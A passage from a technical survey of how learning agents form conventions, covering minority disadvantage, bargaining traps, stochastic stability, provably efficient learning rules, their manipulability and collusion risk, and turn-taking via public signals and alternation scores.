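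A smaller group with a stronger preference could outweigh a larger one. Experimenters set 16 agents with the usual rewards against 8 with a higher reward for their favourite colour. When that reward was very high, the smaller group shifted the field towards its colour. A developer chooses its agent's rewards, so it could exploit this by exaggerating how much its agent gains from a preferred convention.

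Köster and colleagues also found that, among groups with the same average reward, those whose members all cared equally did better than those whose members cared to different degrees. They had expected a few especially keen members to help a group by planting first. With four equal groups, making one colour brighter on the screen was enough to make it win. Brightness did not affect anyone's reward, so it served only as a focal point.

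All the agents in the berry game share one field, so a larger group can outplant a smaller one. Group size has a different effect when agents meet in pairs and can treat members of different groups differently. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, simulated two groups learning to divide ten units. Each agent demands 4, 5 or 6 and receives its demand if the two demands add up to no more than ten. Otherwise both get nothing. Under the replicator dynamic, a standard model of learning, demands that earn more than the group's average become more common.

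When the groups were the same size, nearly 60 per cent of runs ended with an equal split between them, and each group came out ahead in half of the rest. When one group made up 1 per cent of the population, about 62 per cent of runs ended with its members demanding 4 and the majority demanding 6 when the two groups met. Fewer than 7 per cent ended the other way round. The two groups had the same abilities and tastes, and neither was prejudiced against the other.

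The cause is a difference in learning speed. Members of the minority mostly deal with the majority, so they adapt to it quickly, while members of the majority rarely meet the minority and adapt to it slowly. A slow learner is like the driver in Chicken who has locked the steering wheel, because the other side adjusts. Bruner called this the *cultural Red King effect*, after a pattern biologists had described in species that evolve at different speeds.

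Whether fast learning helps or hurts depends on which demand has the highest expected payoff before the partner's behavior has stabilized. If the partner is equally likely to make each of the three possible demands, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Demands available | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

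In the first row, the low demand is the best choice because it always succeeds. Fast learners adopt it, and the slow group then learns that it can demand 6. In the last row, the high demand beats the low one, so fast learners tend to ask for more. The low demand overtakes the high one when it exceeds 2.5. This agrees with the simulations in *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017), which used a different kind of learner, one that chooses the best reply to a limited memory of past encounters. The minority was at a disadvantage when the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, and the effect reversed when it was 1 or 2. The reversal was weaker than the original effect because most of those runs ended in equal splits.

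The effect also reverses in Bach or Stravinsky. An agent facing an undecided partner does best by choosing its own favourite, so fast learners settle on what they prefer and the slow group eventually adopts it. In Bruner's simulations, a minority of 5 per cent got its preferred meeting place in over 64 per cent of runs.

Several realistic changes restore the minority's disadvantage in the division game even when the low demand is only 2. One is risk aversion, which makes a small certain share more attractive. Another is initial suspicion, which O'Connor modelled by having some agents make a high demand when they first met anyone from the other group. With a low demand of 3 and a majority of 90 per cent, increasing this tendency meant that the majority took the larger portion in about 85 per cent of runs, up from 20 per cent. An existing norm of giving the majority more has a similar effect,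 because the minority adapts to it quickly even though it might have done better by holding out.

The effect disappeared when Bruner let the same proportion of each group update its behaviour in every round, since neither group then learned faster. O'Connor's agents also chose best replies, but the minority still learned faster because its memories of the majority filled up sooner. The effect also depends on agents recognising which group a partner belongs to. With a minority of 25 per cent, the disadvantage disappeared once recognition fell below about 95 per cent accuracy, and equal splits became overwhelmingly likely.

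*On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) reports some evidence of the effect in people. In 14 trials with 112 participants, members of minority groups ended up with less. Software agents may differ in learning speed regardless of group size, because a developer can set the speed directly. These models suggest making an agent slow to adapt when it divides a resource in nearly equal shares and quick to adapt in Bach or Stravinsky. But if both developers slow their agents down, the pair may take longer to agree.

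### Habits that are hard to leave

Two equally matched learners can also end up with a poor arrangement. Freeborn, in *Efficiency and Fairness Trade-offs in Two Player Bargaining Games*, simulated pairs that divide a resource of size 1 and have to invent their own demands. Each agent starts with a single option, drawing a new demand at random between 0 and 1, and adds each new demand to its list with a weight of 1. In each round it picks from the list with probability proportional to weight. If the two demands add up to 1 or less, each agent receives its demand and adds the same amount to that demand's weight. For example, if the agents demand 0.2 and 0.4, and those demands have weights of 1 and 2, the weights rise to 1.2 and 2.4. If the demands add up to more than 1, neither agent gets anything and the weights stay the same.

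Suppose one agent has some early luck with a demand of 0.7. Its partner now usually gets nothing when it demands more than 0.3, so it reinforces smaller demands, and the first agent has no reason to ask for less. Both agents also experiment less over time, because the option of inventing a new demand keeps a weight of 1 while the other weights grow. After 10,000 rounds at the average rate of reward, an agent invents a new demand only about once in 4,000 rounds. Freeborn calls the result an *inefficient-unfair trap*. Across 10,000 simulated pairs, the agents collected 78 per cent of the resource on average, and their average fairness score was 0.81, where 1 means equal shares.

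Forgetting can help pairs escape. In one version, each agent had a fixed chance each round of losing one unit of weight from a randomly chosen demand.

| Chance of forgetting per round | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

A little forgetting made the pairs more efficient but less fair, because one agent sometimes lost its high demands before they had built up weight, and the other then took the larger share. With a lot of forgetting, the agents learned almost nothing. Their results were equal on average only because both were guessing, and two random demands secure just a third of the resource. Such equality has little value, since two agents that both get nothing also score 1 for fairness.

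Freeborn emphasises the trade-offs between efficiency and fairness, but the results also include a range where forgetting improved both. At 0.46, the pairs were more efficient than those that never forgot, and their shares were almost equal. Efficiency fell sharply beyond that range, to 0.67 at 0.50. The range also depends on the kind of forgetting. When the agents tended to forget their most heavily reinforced demands, efficiency peaked at 0.87, with fairness at about 0.85, when the chance of forgetting was roughly 0.25. A developer would have to find the right setting for each game, and the partner would have to learn in a compatible way, whereas Freeborn's agents always used the same rule as their partners.

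### Whether mistakes correct an unfair convention

The best argument that trial and error can lead to fairness relies on the mistakes learners make in adaptive play. If mistakes never stop, no convention is permanent, because enough mistakes at once can move the group to another. Young showed that when mistakes are rare, the group typically spends almost all of its time in one particular convention over the long run. That convention is *stochastically stable*, which roughly means that it is the hardest for mistakes to overturn.

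*Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) applies the idea to groups with conflicting interests, such as men and women deciding who owns property in marriage. Each proposes an arrangement, and they get nothing unless their proposals agree. Sole ownership pays the owner 5 and the other partner 1, while joint ownership pays each 3. If women are the sole owners, men will start proposing joint ownership once a quarter of women do so, because both proposals then pay men the same on average (1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1). The easiest way to upset joint ownership is for three eighths of one sex to propose owning nothing, because claiming sole ownership then pays the other sex as much as proposing joint ownership (3/8 × 5 = 5/8 × 3). Joint ownership is therefore harder to upset and prevails in the long run.

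Sharing would still prevail if it paid each partner only 2.3. The total would then be 4.6, compared with 6 under sole ownership, so the process can settle on a more equal division with a smaller total. This happens even though nobody in the model cares about equality, because the people who get least from a convention lose least by abandoning it, so fewer mistakes are enough to make them switch. Young proved more generally that, in games where any mismatch pays nothing, the conventions that survive in the long run are efficient, and the worst-off group's payoff, as a fraction of the most it could get, is close to the highest possible.

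The result connects the process to the fairness rules from bargaining theory. With only two options, the one with the larger product of payoffs prevails, as under the Nash rule. In the asymmetric freight game the products are 4 × 1 and 2 × 2, a tie, so neither format has an advantage. If the agents can choose from a fine enough range of compromises, the process settles close to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In a related model that Young published in 1993, agents receive their demands even when those demands add up to less than the whole, and this small change makes the process select the Nash solution. A fair outcome of this kind therefore depends on details of the game that the agents' developers may not control.

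The long run can also take extremely long to arrive. Suppose there are 30 agents on each side of the asymmetric freight game, they all use format B, and each picks the wrong format by accident one time in forty. The Column agents have a reason to leave B only if at least ten Row agents make that mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 550 million rounds. Mistakes may cluster or persist in practice, which would shorten the wait, but companies that deploy agents for a few years can't rely on it.

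Over realistic periods, trial and error makes conventions somewhat more efficient but does little to make them fair. An agent that keeps mismatching earns nothing, so it has a reason to change. An agent on the losing side of an unequal convention would prefer a different one but earns even less if it switches alone, so it learns to stay. Agents also have less reason to look for a more efficient convention once they have a workable one, because improving it may require several of them to change together or to do work that mostly benefits others. Which side gets the larger share depends on early luck, numbers and learning speed, none of which entitles an agent to more.

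## Learning rules proved to reach efficient outcomes

Agents in the berry game could settle on a convention that gave them half of what another would have. A developer who wants more assurance can look for a learning rule with a proof that it leads to efficient outcomes. Usually, the proof shows that if every agent runs the rule, play either ends at an efficient outcome with high probability or spends nearly all of its time at one. The theorems differ in which efficient outcome the agents reach and how long reaching it may take.

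*Learning Near-Pareto-Optimal Conventions in Polynomial Time* (Wang and Sandholm, 2003) gave an early proof that agents that prefer different conventions can learn a nearly efficient one. Two agents repeatedly play a coordination game with noisy rewards and payoffs they do not know in advance. In the easier version, each agent also sees the other's rewards. Both play at random until they have estimated the payoff table well enough to identify the conventions. They then set every entry to zero except those for conventions that no other convention beats for both agents. On this reduced table they run a variant of Young's adaptive play, in which an agent keeps each choice for a fixed number of rounds and stops learning once the pair has matched throughout such a block. The developer can make the probability of a nearly efficient result as close to 1 as desired, and the time needed grows only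 polynomially with the number of options and the precision required.

In the asymmetric freight game, the reduced table is the same as the original, because neither match is better for both agents. Either match satisfies the theorem, so whether Column gets 1 or 2 from then on depends on luck in the early rounds.

The harder version hides each agent's rewards from the other. Wang and Sandholm assume that the agents also don't want to signal their preferences, since a partner might exploit them later. Here, occasional random choices weed out bad conventions, because play rarely stays long at one that is worse for both. But the agents have to stop randomising at the same moment, without talking. In Wang and Sandholm's solution, both agents feed the history of play into the same hash function, which scrambles its input but always gives the same output for the same input, and use the results as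 shared random numbers. This works, but two companies would have to agree on the hash function in advance, and if they can do that, they could probably agree on a data format directly.

### Learning from one's own rewards alone

In 2012, Marden, Young and Pao proposed a rule in which an agent sees only its own actions and rewards. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) restates it as follows. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each agent stores a benchmark, which is an action and the reward it brought, and has a "mood" that is either content or discontent. A content agent repeats its benchmark action except for very rare experiments. If its reward changes, it usually becomes discontent, and a discontent agent chooses at random. After each random choice, it becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u), where ε is a small number and u is the reward it just received. If it becomes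 content, it takes that action and reward as its new benchmark.

In the freight game, dividing the payoffs by 5 makes a match on B pay (0.8, 0.2) and a match on S pay (0.4, 0.4). When two discontent agents happen to match on B, both become content with probability ε^0.2 × ε^0.8 = ε. On S the probability is ε^0.6 × ε^0.6 = ε^1.2, which is smaller. Multiplying the probabilities adds the exponents, so the match with the larger total reward is easier to enter. Both matches are equally hard to leave, since a single experiment upsets either. As ε shrinks, the agents therefore spend almost all of their time at B.

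The theorem holds in any finite game where every group of agents can affect the reward of someone outside it. The selected outcome need not be an equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives the largest total reward, the agents end up cooperating even though each would gain by defecting.

But the wait can be extremely long. For the pair to spend 99 per cent of the time at B in the freight example, ε has to be about 10⁻¹⁰. A content agent experiments with probability at most ε², so a pair that settled on S first would stay there for more than 10¹⁹ rounds on average.

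### One bit of feedback, step by step

A little communication gives a much better guarantee. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025), each agent broadcasts one bit per round to signal whether it is satisfied. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) extends the idea to games in which the agents' choices also affect the situation they face next. Each agent sees the current situation, its own actions and rewards, and the other agents' bits, but not their actions or rewards.

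The developer chooses what the rule maximises. With total reward as the objective, the freight agents would proceed like this:

1. Each agent picks B or S at random and keeps to it for a phase of many rounds. Occasional random deviations let it estimate what the other option would have earned.
2. At the end of the phase, an agent that could have done better by switching broadcasts 0. This rules out every mismatch.
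3. Otherwise, the agent works out its shortfall, the most it could ever get minus what it got, and broadcasts 1 with probability ξ^shortfall. The constant ξ is the same for both agents, say 0.1.
4. Each agent counts how often it was using each option when both broadcast 1.
5. When exploration ends, each agent commits to the option with the higher count.

| Outcome | Row's shortfall | Column's shortfall | Chance that both broadcast 1 |
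|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 0 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Mismatch | | | 0 |

In 400 phases, the agents match on each format about 100 times. They jointly approve B about ten times and S about once, so they commit to B and get (4, 1). Neither agent has calculated a total or learned the other's payoffs.

Kiremitci and colleagues measure speed by *regret*, the total welfare lost compared with playing the best equilibrium from the start. Expected regret is bounded by a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, plus a term proportional to the rate of random deviations. Playing ten times as long adds only a fixed amount to the logarithmic term, though that amount can be large. They tested the method on games with three agents, three states and three actions, which allow 19,683 combinations of policies. Welfare came close to the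 optimum, but the version that explores first and then commits used a million exploration phases of 200 or 250 rounds each. The number of possible policies also grows exponentially with the number of states.

If the developer prefers the product of rewards, as in the Nash rule, the two matches tie and the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes a single best equilibrium. The freight agents would probably still coordinate, since they count only jointly approved phases, but the format would depend on luck. They also could not find the even lottery that the Nash rule recommends, because the method searches only policies that always take the same action in the same situation. The proof covers many objectives and gives no reason to prefer one, so a developer who picks the total is also choosing that Column gets 1.

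### Protecting the worst-off agent

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, designed a rule that favours the agent with the lowest reward. Each agent sees the others' actions and holds a belief about how they play. It plays a near-best reply to that belief for many rounds, then sometimes tests the belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent still replaces it with probability ξ^u, where u is the agent's expected reward. This probability is higher when u is lower, so agents with low expected rewards disrupt an arrangement more often.

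With ξ = 0.01, when both agents choose B, Column has a 0.01 probability of replacing a belief that has passed its test. When both choose S, that probability is 0.0001 for each agent. If the agents test equally often, these disruptions are about fifty times as frequent at B. As ξ shrinks, the agents spend almost all of their time at approximate equilibria where the lowest reward is as high as possible, which in this game is S. Column gets more at S than at B, but the total reward falls from 5 to 4.

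*Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks under a more explicit constraint. It maximises total reward while trying to keep each agent's *swap regret* below a limit. Swap regret is what an agent would have gained by replacing an action it took with another. Lee and colleagues argue that a separate limit for each agent leads to more balanced outcomes, because an agent that always gives way will have high regret. That argument fails in Bach or Stravinsky. If both agents always choose B, Column earns only 1 but would get nothing by switching, so it has no regret. The outcome (4, 1) therefore satisfies the constraint, and maximising total reward favours staying there.

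The theory behind the method is also weaker than the theorems above, because it connects low regret with approximate correlated equilibrium but does not prove that the agents reach an efficient one. During training, the method uses a central network with access to every agent's observations and actions, which separate companies may not want to share.

The experiments don't show a clear gain in fairness. In Harvest, where apples regrow faster when more apples nearby are left unpicked, Phi-Actor-Critic collected a total reward of 134, compared with 117 for MAPPO, a standard training method. But it shared rewards less equally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.26 against MAPPO's 0.18, where 0 means equal shares. In a game of tag, the gap between agents' accumulated regrets was 54 under Phi-Actor-Critic and about 2,190 under MAPPO, but the mean reward was only 13, compared with MAPPO's 228. When Lee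 and colleagues removed the regret constraint in that game, reward and total regret hardly changed, so something else in the method probably accounts for most of the difference from MAPPO.

### When one agent departs from the rule

Every guarantee so far assumes that all agents run the same rule. Using the same rule is itself a convention that developers would have to agree on, even though they may prefer different rules. Shah and Marden examined what happens when one agent doesn't follow the 2012 rule. An agent that acts at random leaves all the others discontent in the long run. An agent that never changes its action can do better than one that follows the rule. If Column always chooses S in the freight game, Row learns to choose S too, and Column gets 2 instead of 1.

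Shah and Marden then proved that this weakness affects every rule that uses only an agent's own actions and rewards and maximises the total in every game of the class described above. For any such rule, there is a game in which at least one agent gains by switching to a different rule. In the proof, an agent runs the approved rule on distorted rewards. Since the others cannot see its true rewards, learning proceeds as if the distorted ones were real. With the freight payoffs divided by 5, Column's developer could enter 0.2 as 0.01 and 0.4 as 0.9. The apparent total is then 0.81 at B and 1.3 at S, so the rule leads both agents to S.

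The one-bit signal can be exploited in a similar way. Kiremitci and colleagues note that an agent gains weight in the objective by using a smaller ξ. If Column uses 0.001 while Row keeps 0.1, the chance of joint approval falls to 0.001 at B and stays at 0.01 at S, so S wins. Row's developer can respond by also using 0.001. B then wins again, but the agents approve it a hundred times less often than at first, so learning takes much longer.

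Rules that favour the worst-off agent can be manipulated in the same way. Yang and Wu give an example in which the two matches give rewards of (2, 1) and (1, 2), and both persist in the long run. If the second player subtracts 0.1 from its reward when deciding whether to explore, only the match it prefers persists. In all these cases, an agent gains by being harder to satisfy. Shah and Marden suggest that a robust rule may need communication or coordination, but the one-bit method shows that communication isn't enough if agents can misreport.

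### Efficient for whom

These theorems define efficiency only in terms of the agents in the game, so an efficient outcome can still harm everyone else. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, extended the rule that protects the worst-off agent to repeated games. They applied it to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

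Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the one-round equilibrium, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If each cuts its output to 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. The second outcome is better for both firms and equal, so it looks good by most of the standards applied to agents so far. But the firms gain only 4 in total, while customers' surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by 14, from 32 to 18.

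Either firm could earn more in the short run by raising its output, so the arrangement needs a deterrent. In Wang and Wu's proof, firms that observe a deviation return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods. Wang and Wu proved that if firms are patient, remember enough past periods, observe output accurately and use suitable learning settings, the lowest profit any firm makes in every long-run outcome is higher than the lowest in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their joint profit can come arbitrarily close to that of a monopoly. The collusion follows from selecting the stable arrangement that is best for the worst-off firm, even though no firm's learning rule has joint profit as its objective.

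This result shows that a rule can treat the participating agents fairly and still produce an outcome that a competition authority would want to prevent. It doesn't show that ordinary pricing software will collude, because the procedure requires firms to know the model of the game and to learn in coordinated periods with restarts, which real competitors would not normally arrange.

Dafoe and colleagues warned in their 2020 agenda that better cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group and weaken competition that benefits society. In the two-firm example, collusion gives the firms higher profits, but adding the customers' surplus reverses the ranking, with a total of 64 under competition and 54 under collusion. A learning rule that maximised this wider total would choose competition, but customers are not agents in the game, so no agent's reward includes their losses.

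## Sharing by taking turns or following a public signal

If the freight agents settle permanently on one format, one company does worse than the other in every round, even when a theorem guarantees that the outcome is efficient. They can avoid this by switching formats over time. In Bach or Stravinsky, agents that use B in odd rounds and S in even rounds never mismatch, and each averages 2.5, as in the correlated equilibrium with a shared coin. Neither taking turns nor following the coin needs enforcement once it is running, because an agent that deviates alone gets nothing in that round.

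Each agent's choice can also be described as insisting on its own favourite format or yielding to its partner's. When one insists and the other yields, they match, and the agent that insisted gets 3 while the other gets 2. When both insist or both yield, they mismatch. Agreeing on a format is therefore the same problem as taking different roles, so research on sharing a radio channel or a road also applies.

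### Who goes first

Before agents can alternate, they have to settle who starts. *Multi-Agent Learning for Resource Allocation Problems* (Cigler, 2013) builds on a solution Bhaskar proposed in 2000. Two agents want the same resource, and each chooses at random whether to use it until one does and the other holds back. From then on they follow a fixed convention. An agent gains 1 by using the resource alone, gets 0 by holding back, and loses 2 if both use it.

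The convention that agents will later follow affects how hard they compete at the start. Suppose the first agent to succeed keeps the resource for good. An agent that holds back then gets nothing, and in equilibrium trying must be worth no more than holding back, or both agents would always try. The agents therefore collide so often that the losses cancel out the value of winning the resource, and each expects a total payoff of zero. If the agents alternate instead, the one that loses the first turn has only a short wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, Cigler's equations give each agent an expected payoff of about 4 out of a possible 5. The fairer convention is also less wasteful because the agents have less to gain by competing for the first turn. The agent that goes first has an advantage of about 11 per cent, since each of its rewards comes one round sooner.

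### A signal with no meaning of its own

With many agents, a fixed rotation is harder to set up. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, use a public signal instead. Their agents share a number of radio channels, and an agent learns only whether its own transmission succeeded or whether a channel it listened to was free. In every round, all agents see the same random number, which might come from a clock or the decimal part of a share price. The number has nothing to do with the channels. The agents give it a meaning by learning a separate allocation for each value:

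1. For every possible number, each agent picks a channel at random and stores it in a table.
2. When a number appears, each agent looks up its entry and transmits on that channel.
3. An agent that succeeds keeps the entry. An agent that collides deletes it with a fixed probability, and then stays silent when that number comes up again.
4. A silent agent listens to a random channel. If the channel is free, the agent enters it in its table for that number.

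Successful agents never move and silent agents only take free channels, so eventually exactly one agent uses each channel for each signal value. Cigler and Faltings proved that the expected time to reach this state grows only polynomially with the numbers of agents, channels and signal values.

Luck decides who gets each number, so shares tend to be more equal when there are more numbers. Two agents that share one channel and see four possible numbers might split them three to one. Cigler measures fairness with the Jain index, which is the square of the total allocation divided by the product of the number of agents and the sum of the squared allocations. It equals 1 when all shares are equal, and here it is 4²/(2 × (3² + 1²)) = 0.8. For N agents, C channels and K numbers, he derives a fairness level of CK/(CK + N − C). Two agents on one channel score 0.5 with a single number, because one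 of them gets everything, and 0.91 with ten numbers. If 64 agents share one channel, they need more than 567 numbers to exceed 0.9. Learning also takes longer with more numbers, roughly in proportion to K in Cigler's simulations.

The formula assumes that all agents start together. Cigler also simulated a single channel where a quarter of the agents started and the rest joined one at a time. When newcomers tried to transmit on every number, the last quarter to arrive got about 4.5 times as much use of the channel as the first quarter. When newcomers tried only a share of the numbers based on the size of the group, they got about a fifth as much as the first quarter, because they collided on every number they tried, while each established agent collided on only a few of its numbers and so gave up less.

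Cigler and Faltings report that another team ran the algorithm on real wireless devices, using the transmitted data itself as the signal, and got two to three times the throughput of a random-access protocol. But the algorithm depends on agents being willing to back off. An agent that never backs off will drive the others off its channel for every value of the signal.

Danassis and Faltings (2019), in *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, deal with such bullies by adding a monitor. Under their convention of courtesy, every agent that collides backs off with the same constant probability. They set the number of signal values to the number of agents per resource, so that each agent can have one turn per cycle. The monitor, such as a wireless access point, counts successful uses and punishes any agent that takes more than one turn per cycle, for instance by refusing to relay its data. They proved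 that, with this monitor, a sufficiently patient agent can gain only a negligible fraction by departing from the convention.

In simulations with 16 agents and four resources, courtesy gave every agent an equal share. EXP3, a standard algorithm that learns from its own rewards, had a Jain index of 0.25, the score when four agents hold everything. Courtesy also reached full use of the resources more than a hundred times faster than the learning algorithms that Danassis and Faltings compared it with. However, the exact equality comes from the monitor's quota, and courtesy mainly makes learning faster. Early collisions also greatly reduced payoffs in large groups. With 256 agents, 16 resources and a discount factor of 0.99, the average discounted payoff was −23, compared with about −100 for EXP3. The method assumes that every resource is worth the same to every agent, which isn't true of the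 freight agents' formats.

### How people learn to alternate

People can often work out a rotation without a monitor or any conversation, especially if they can see what the other person is about to do. In *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) recruited 284 pairs online to play a game they call Battle of the Exes. Two former partners want coffee at the same time, one café is better than the other, and neither enjoys the break if they meet. On screen, each player moved a marker to one of two targets. One target paid 1 cent, and the other paid 2 or 4 cents depending on the game. If both players went to the same target, neither got anything. This is the insist-or-yield version of Bach or Stravinsky with different payoffs.

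In half the conditions, players committed to a target before either marker moved. In the others, they could watch each other and change course at any time. Pairs who could change course earned 84 per cent of the available money, compared with about 70 per cent for the rest. Hawkins and Goldstone scored fairness by counting each player's wins at the better target and dividing the smaller count by the larger. In the 4-cent games, the average score was 0.69 when players could change course and 0.51 when they could not. In the 2-cent games, the scores were 0.69 and 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant.

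Visible movement helped because it let one player turn away when both headed for the better target, and still collect 1 cent. Players who had committed in advance discovered the clash only when they had lost the round. Hawkins and Goldstone also measured how long disputes lasted. At first, disputes were longer in the 4-cent games than in the 2-cent games, but a third of the way through they had become shorter, and play was more predictable from one round to the next. With only 2 cents at stake, pairs kept settling each round as it came. Reacting in time can therefore lead to a convention or make one unnecessary, depending on how much is at stake.

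Some pairs relied on a public signal. The computer placed the better payoff at the top or bottom of the screen at random, so a pair could share it fairly if one player always went up and the other always went down. Players who had to commit in advance did this more often.

Without visible movement, alternation can take a long time to discover. Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, in *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, had 24 pairs choose between a motorway and a side road at least 300 times. A player alone on the motorway got 300 points while the player on the side road lost 100. If both took the motorway, they got nothing, and if both took the side road, they each lost 200. The motorway was the better choice in any single round, whatever the other player did, but alternating gave each player an average of 100. Seventeen pairs learned to alternate, usually after many rounds on the motorway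 together.

Most players found the pattern by accident. Helbing and colleagues derived that if two players switch roads with frequencies r₁ and r₂, they should first swap places by chance after about 2/(r₁r₂) rounds. That is 50 rounds if each switches one time in five, and 200 if each switches one time in ten. Four players who each switch one time in five would need almost 1,700 rounds. But pairs who had already learned to alternate always established a rotation quickly when they were combined into groups of four.

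### Simple learners in the same games

*Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) tested software agents in Battle of the Exes. The agents used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the long-run reward expected from each action in each situation, and they could remember the outcome of the previous round. When the agents committed in advance, they learned to take turns only if they weighted future rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones (a discount factor above 0.995) and trained for more than 100,000 rounds. The paper puts the figure for people at about 25 rounds. Visible movement did not help these agents as it had helped people. They learned to put off the decision by changing direction endlessly, so the experimenters had to impose a time limit.

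Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla then gave the agents *loss aversion*, which they define as a dislike of getting less than the partner. Each agent compared its total over the last two rounds with its partner's and subtracted a fraction α of any shortfall from its current reward. With payoffs of 3 and 2 and α = 0.5, an agent that yields twice in a row has 4 against its partner's 6, so its latest reward of 2 falls to 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the agents alternate, both have 5 and nothing is subtracted. With α = 0.5, average fairness scores approached 1 within 10,000 rounds, both with and without visible movement.

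Helbing and colleagues got alternation from a simple learner without changing its rewards. Their simulated drivers dropped a response when its payoff fell below their recent average, and experimented less as their payoffs improved. Drivers that never experimented didn't learn to alternate. The average covered two rounds, and averaging over an odd number of rounds could make cooperation break down. The loss-averse agents also looked back over two rounds, which Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla say was important for their results. Two rounds is one cycle of alternation between two agents, so in both cases the designers had built in part of the convention.

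The fairness scores for the loss-averse agents are weaker evidence of turn-taking than they seem. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla compared how often each agent got the higher reward, and gave a perfect score to any pair in which neither ever did. Some of their pairs may therefore have tied in every round. Even without such ties, equal counts don't show that the agents took turns.

### Equal totals and unequal access

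Suppose agents A and B share a resource for ten rounds, and each use is worth 1. In both sequences below, each agent gets five uses and no round is wasted.

| Order of use | A's total | B's total | A's total, discounted at 0.9 | B's total, discounted at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A A B B B B B | 5 | 5 | 4.10 | 2.42 |
| A B A B A B A B A B | 5 | 5 | 3.43 | 3.09 |

In the blocked sequence, B waits five rounds and gets nothing if the relationship ends halfway. A measure based only on totals gives both sequences the same fairness score.

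In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) designed scores that depend on the order of wins. They tested them in the honey-jar game, in which bear cubs start a few steps from a jar. In each round, every cub either moves one step closer or stays put, and all can see one another's positions. The episode ends when at least one cub reaches the jar. A cub that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each of them gets a small fixed share. If all arrive together, nobody gets anything. Cubs that don't reach the jar get nothing. In *perfect alternation*, each of the n cubs wins alone exactly once in every run of n consecutive episodes.

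The main score, CALT, is an average over every such run. For each run, it divides the number of different agents that reached the jar by the total number of arrivals, squares the result and lowers it further for ties. With two agents, the run A B scores 1, and A A scores (1/2)² = 0.25. The blocked sequence contains nine overlapping pairs, of which eight score 0.25 and one scores 1, for an average of 0.33. The alternating sequence scores 1. Two agents that move at random score 0.486, so the blocked sequence falls below chance.

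Papadopoulos and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in groups of different sizes. The results below are for agents that could remember who won the previous episode. The last column shows how many agents would have to alternate perfectly to produce the same score if the rest of the group never reached the jar.

| Agents | CALT, random play | CALT, Q-learning | Difference | Equivalent alternating agents |
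|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.322 | −34% | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.142 | −60% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.062 | −74% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.147 | 0.047 | −68% | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.048 | −57% | 2.19 |

Conventional scores barely reflected this. They often exceeded 0.9, and in groups of five the ratio of the lowest to the highest total reward was 0.96. Two agents playing at random scored 0.97 on a similar ratio of solo wins. These ratios also leave out any agent whose count is zero, so shutting an agent out completely doesn't lower them.

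Memory made little difference to CALT in groups of up to five. In groups of eight, agents scored 0.047 with memory and 0.025 without it. Ten agents without memory did only as well as 1.28 perfectly alternating agents. Memory made a bigger difference to EALT, a score that emphasises solo wins. Without memory, the shortfall against random play grew from 20 per cent in groups of two to 92 per cent in groups of ten. With memory, the shortfall peaked at 76 per cent in groups of five and was only 10 per cent in groups of ten.

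The agents without memory seem unable to represent a rotation, although Papadopoulos and colleagues say that both versions could in principle. Every episode starts from the same positions, so once their policies were fixed, these agents would keep repeating the same episode. Agents that remember the last winner have enough information to rotate, since each could move only after the agent before it in a fixed order had won, but they fail to learn to do so. Giving way brings a reward only several episodes later, and Q-learning struggles to connect the two. Alternation improved while the agents were still experimenting, then fell below chance as they experimented less.

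The result for two agents may partly reflect short training. They trained for 1,000 episodes, whereas Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's agents needed more than 100,000 rounds in a related game. Short training is less likely to explain the results for larger groups, since the groups of ten trained for about 385,000 episodes. A neural-network version with three agents did no better than the table-based one. All the main results come from one game and one set of learning parameters. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that any agent lost out, because it can reflect ties or long blocks of wins. Patient agents that expect to keep meeting have little reason to object to short blocks. The order of wins matters more when agents lose something by waiting or either side might leave.

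### When one agent values its turn more

Perfect alternation gives agents equal access, but they benefit equally only if a turn is worth the same to everyone. Papadopoulos and colleagues make that assumption when they show that no agent envies another at the end of a cycle. Strict alternation would still produce no envy if one agent valued every turn more than another did, because each agent uses its own values to compare its schedule with the other's, and both schedules contain the same number of turns. But the agents' gains can be unequal. In the asymmetric freight game, alternating gives Row an average of 3 and Column 1.5, and only some of the fairness rules accept that split.

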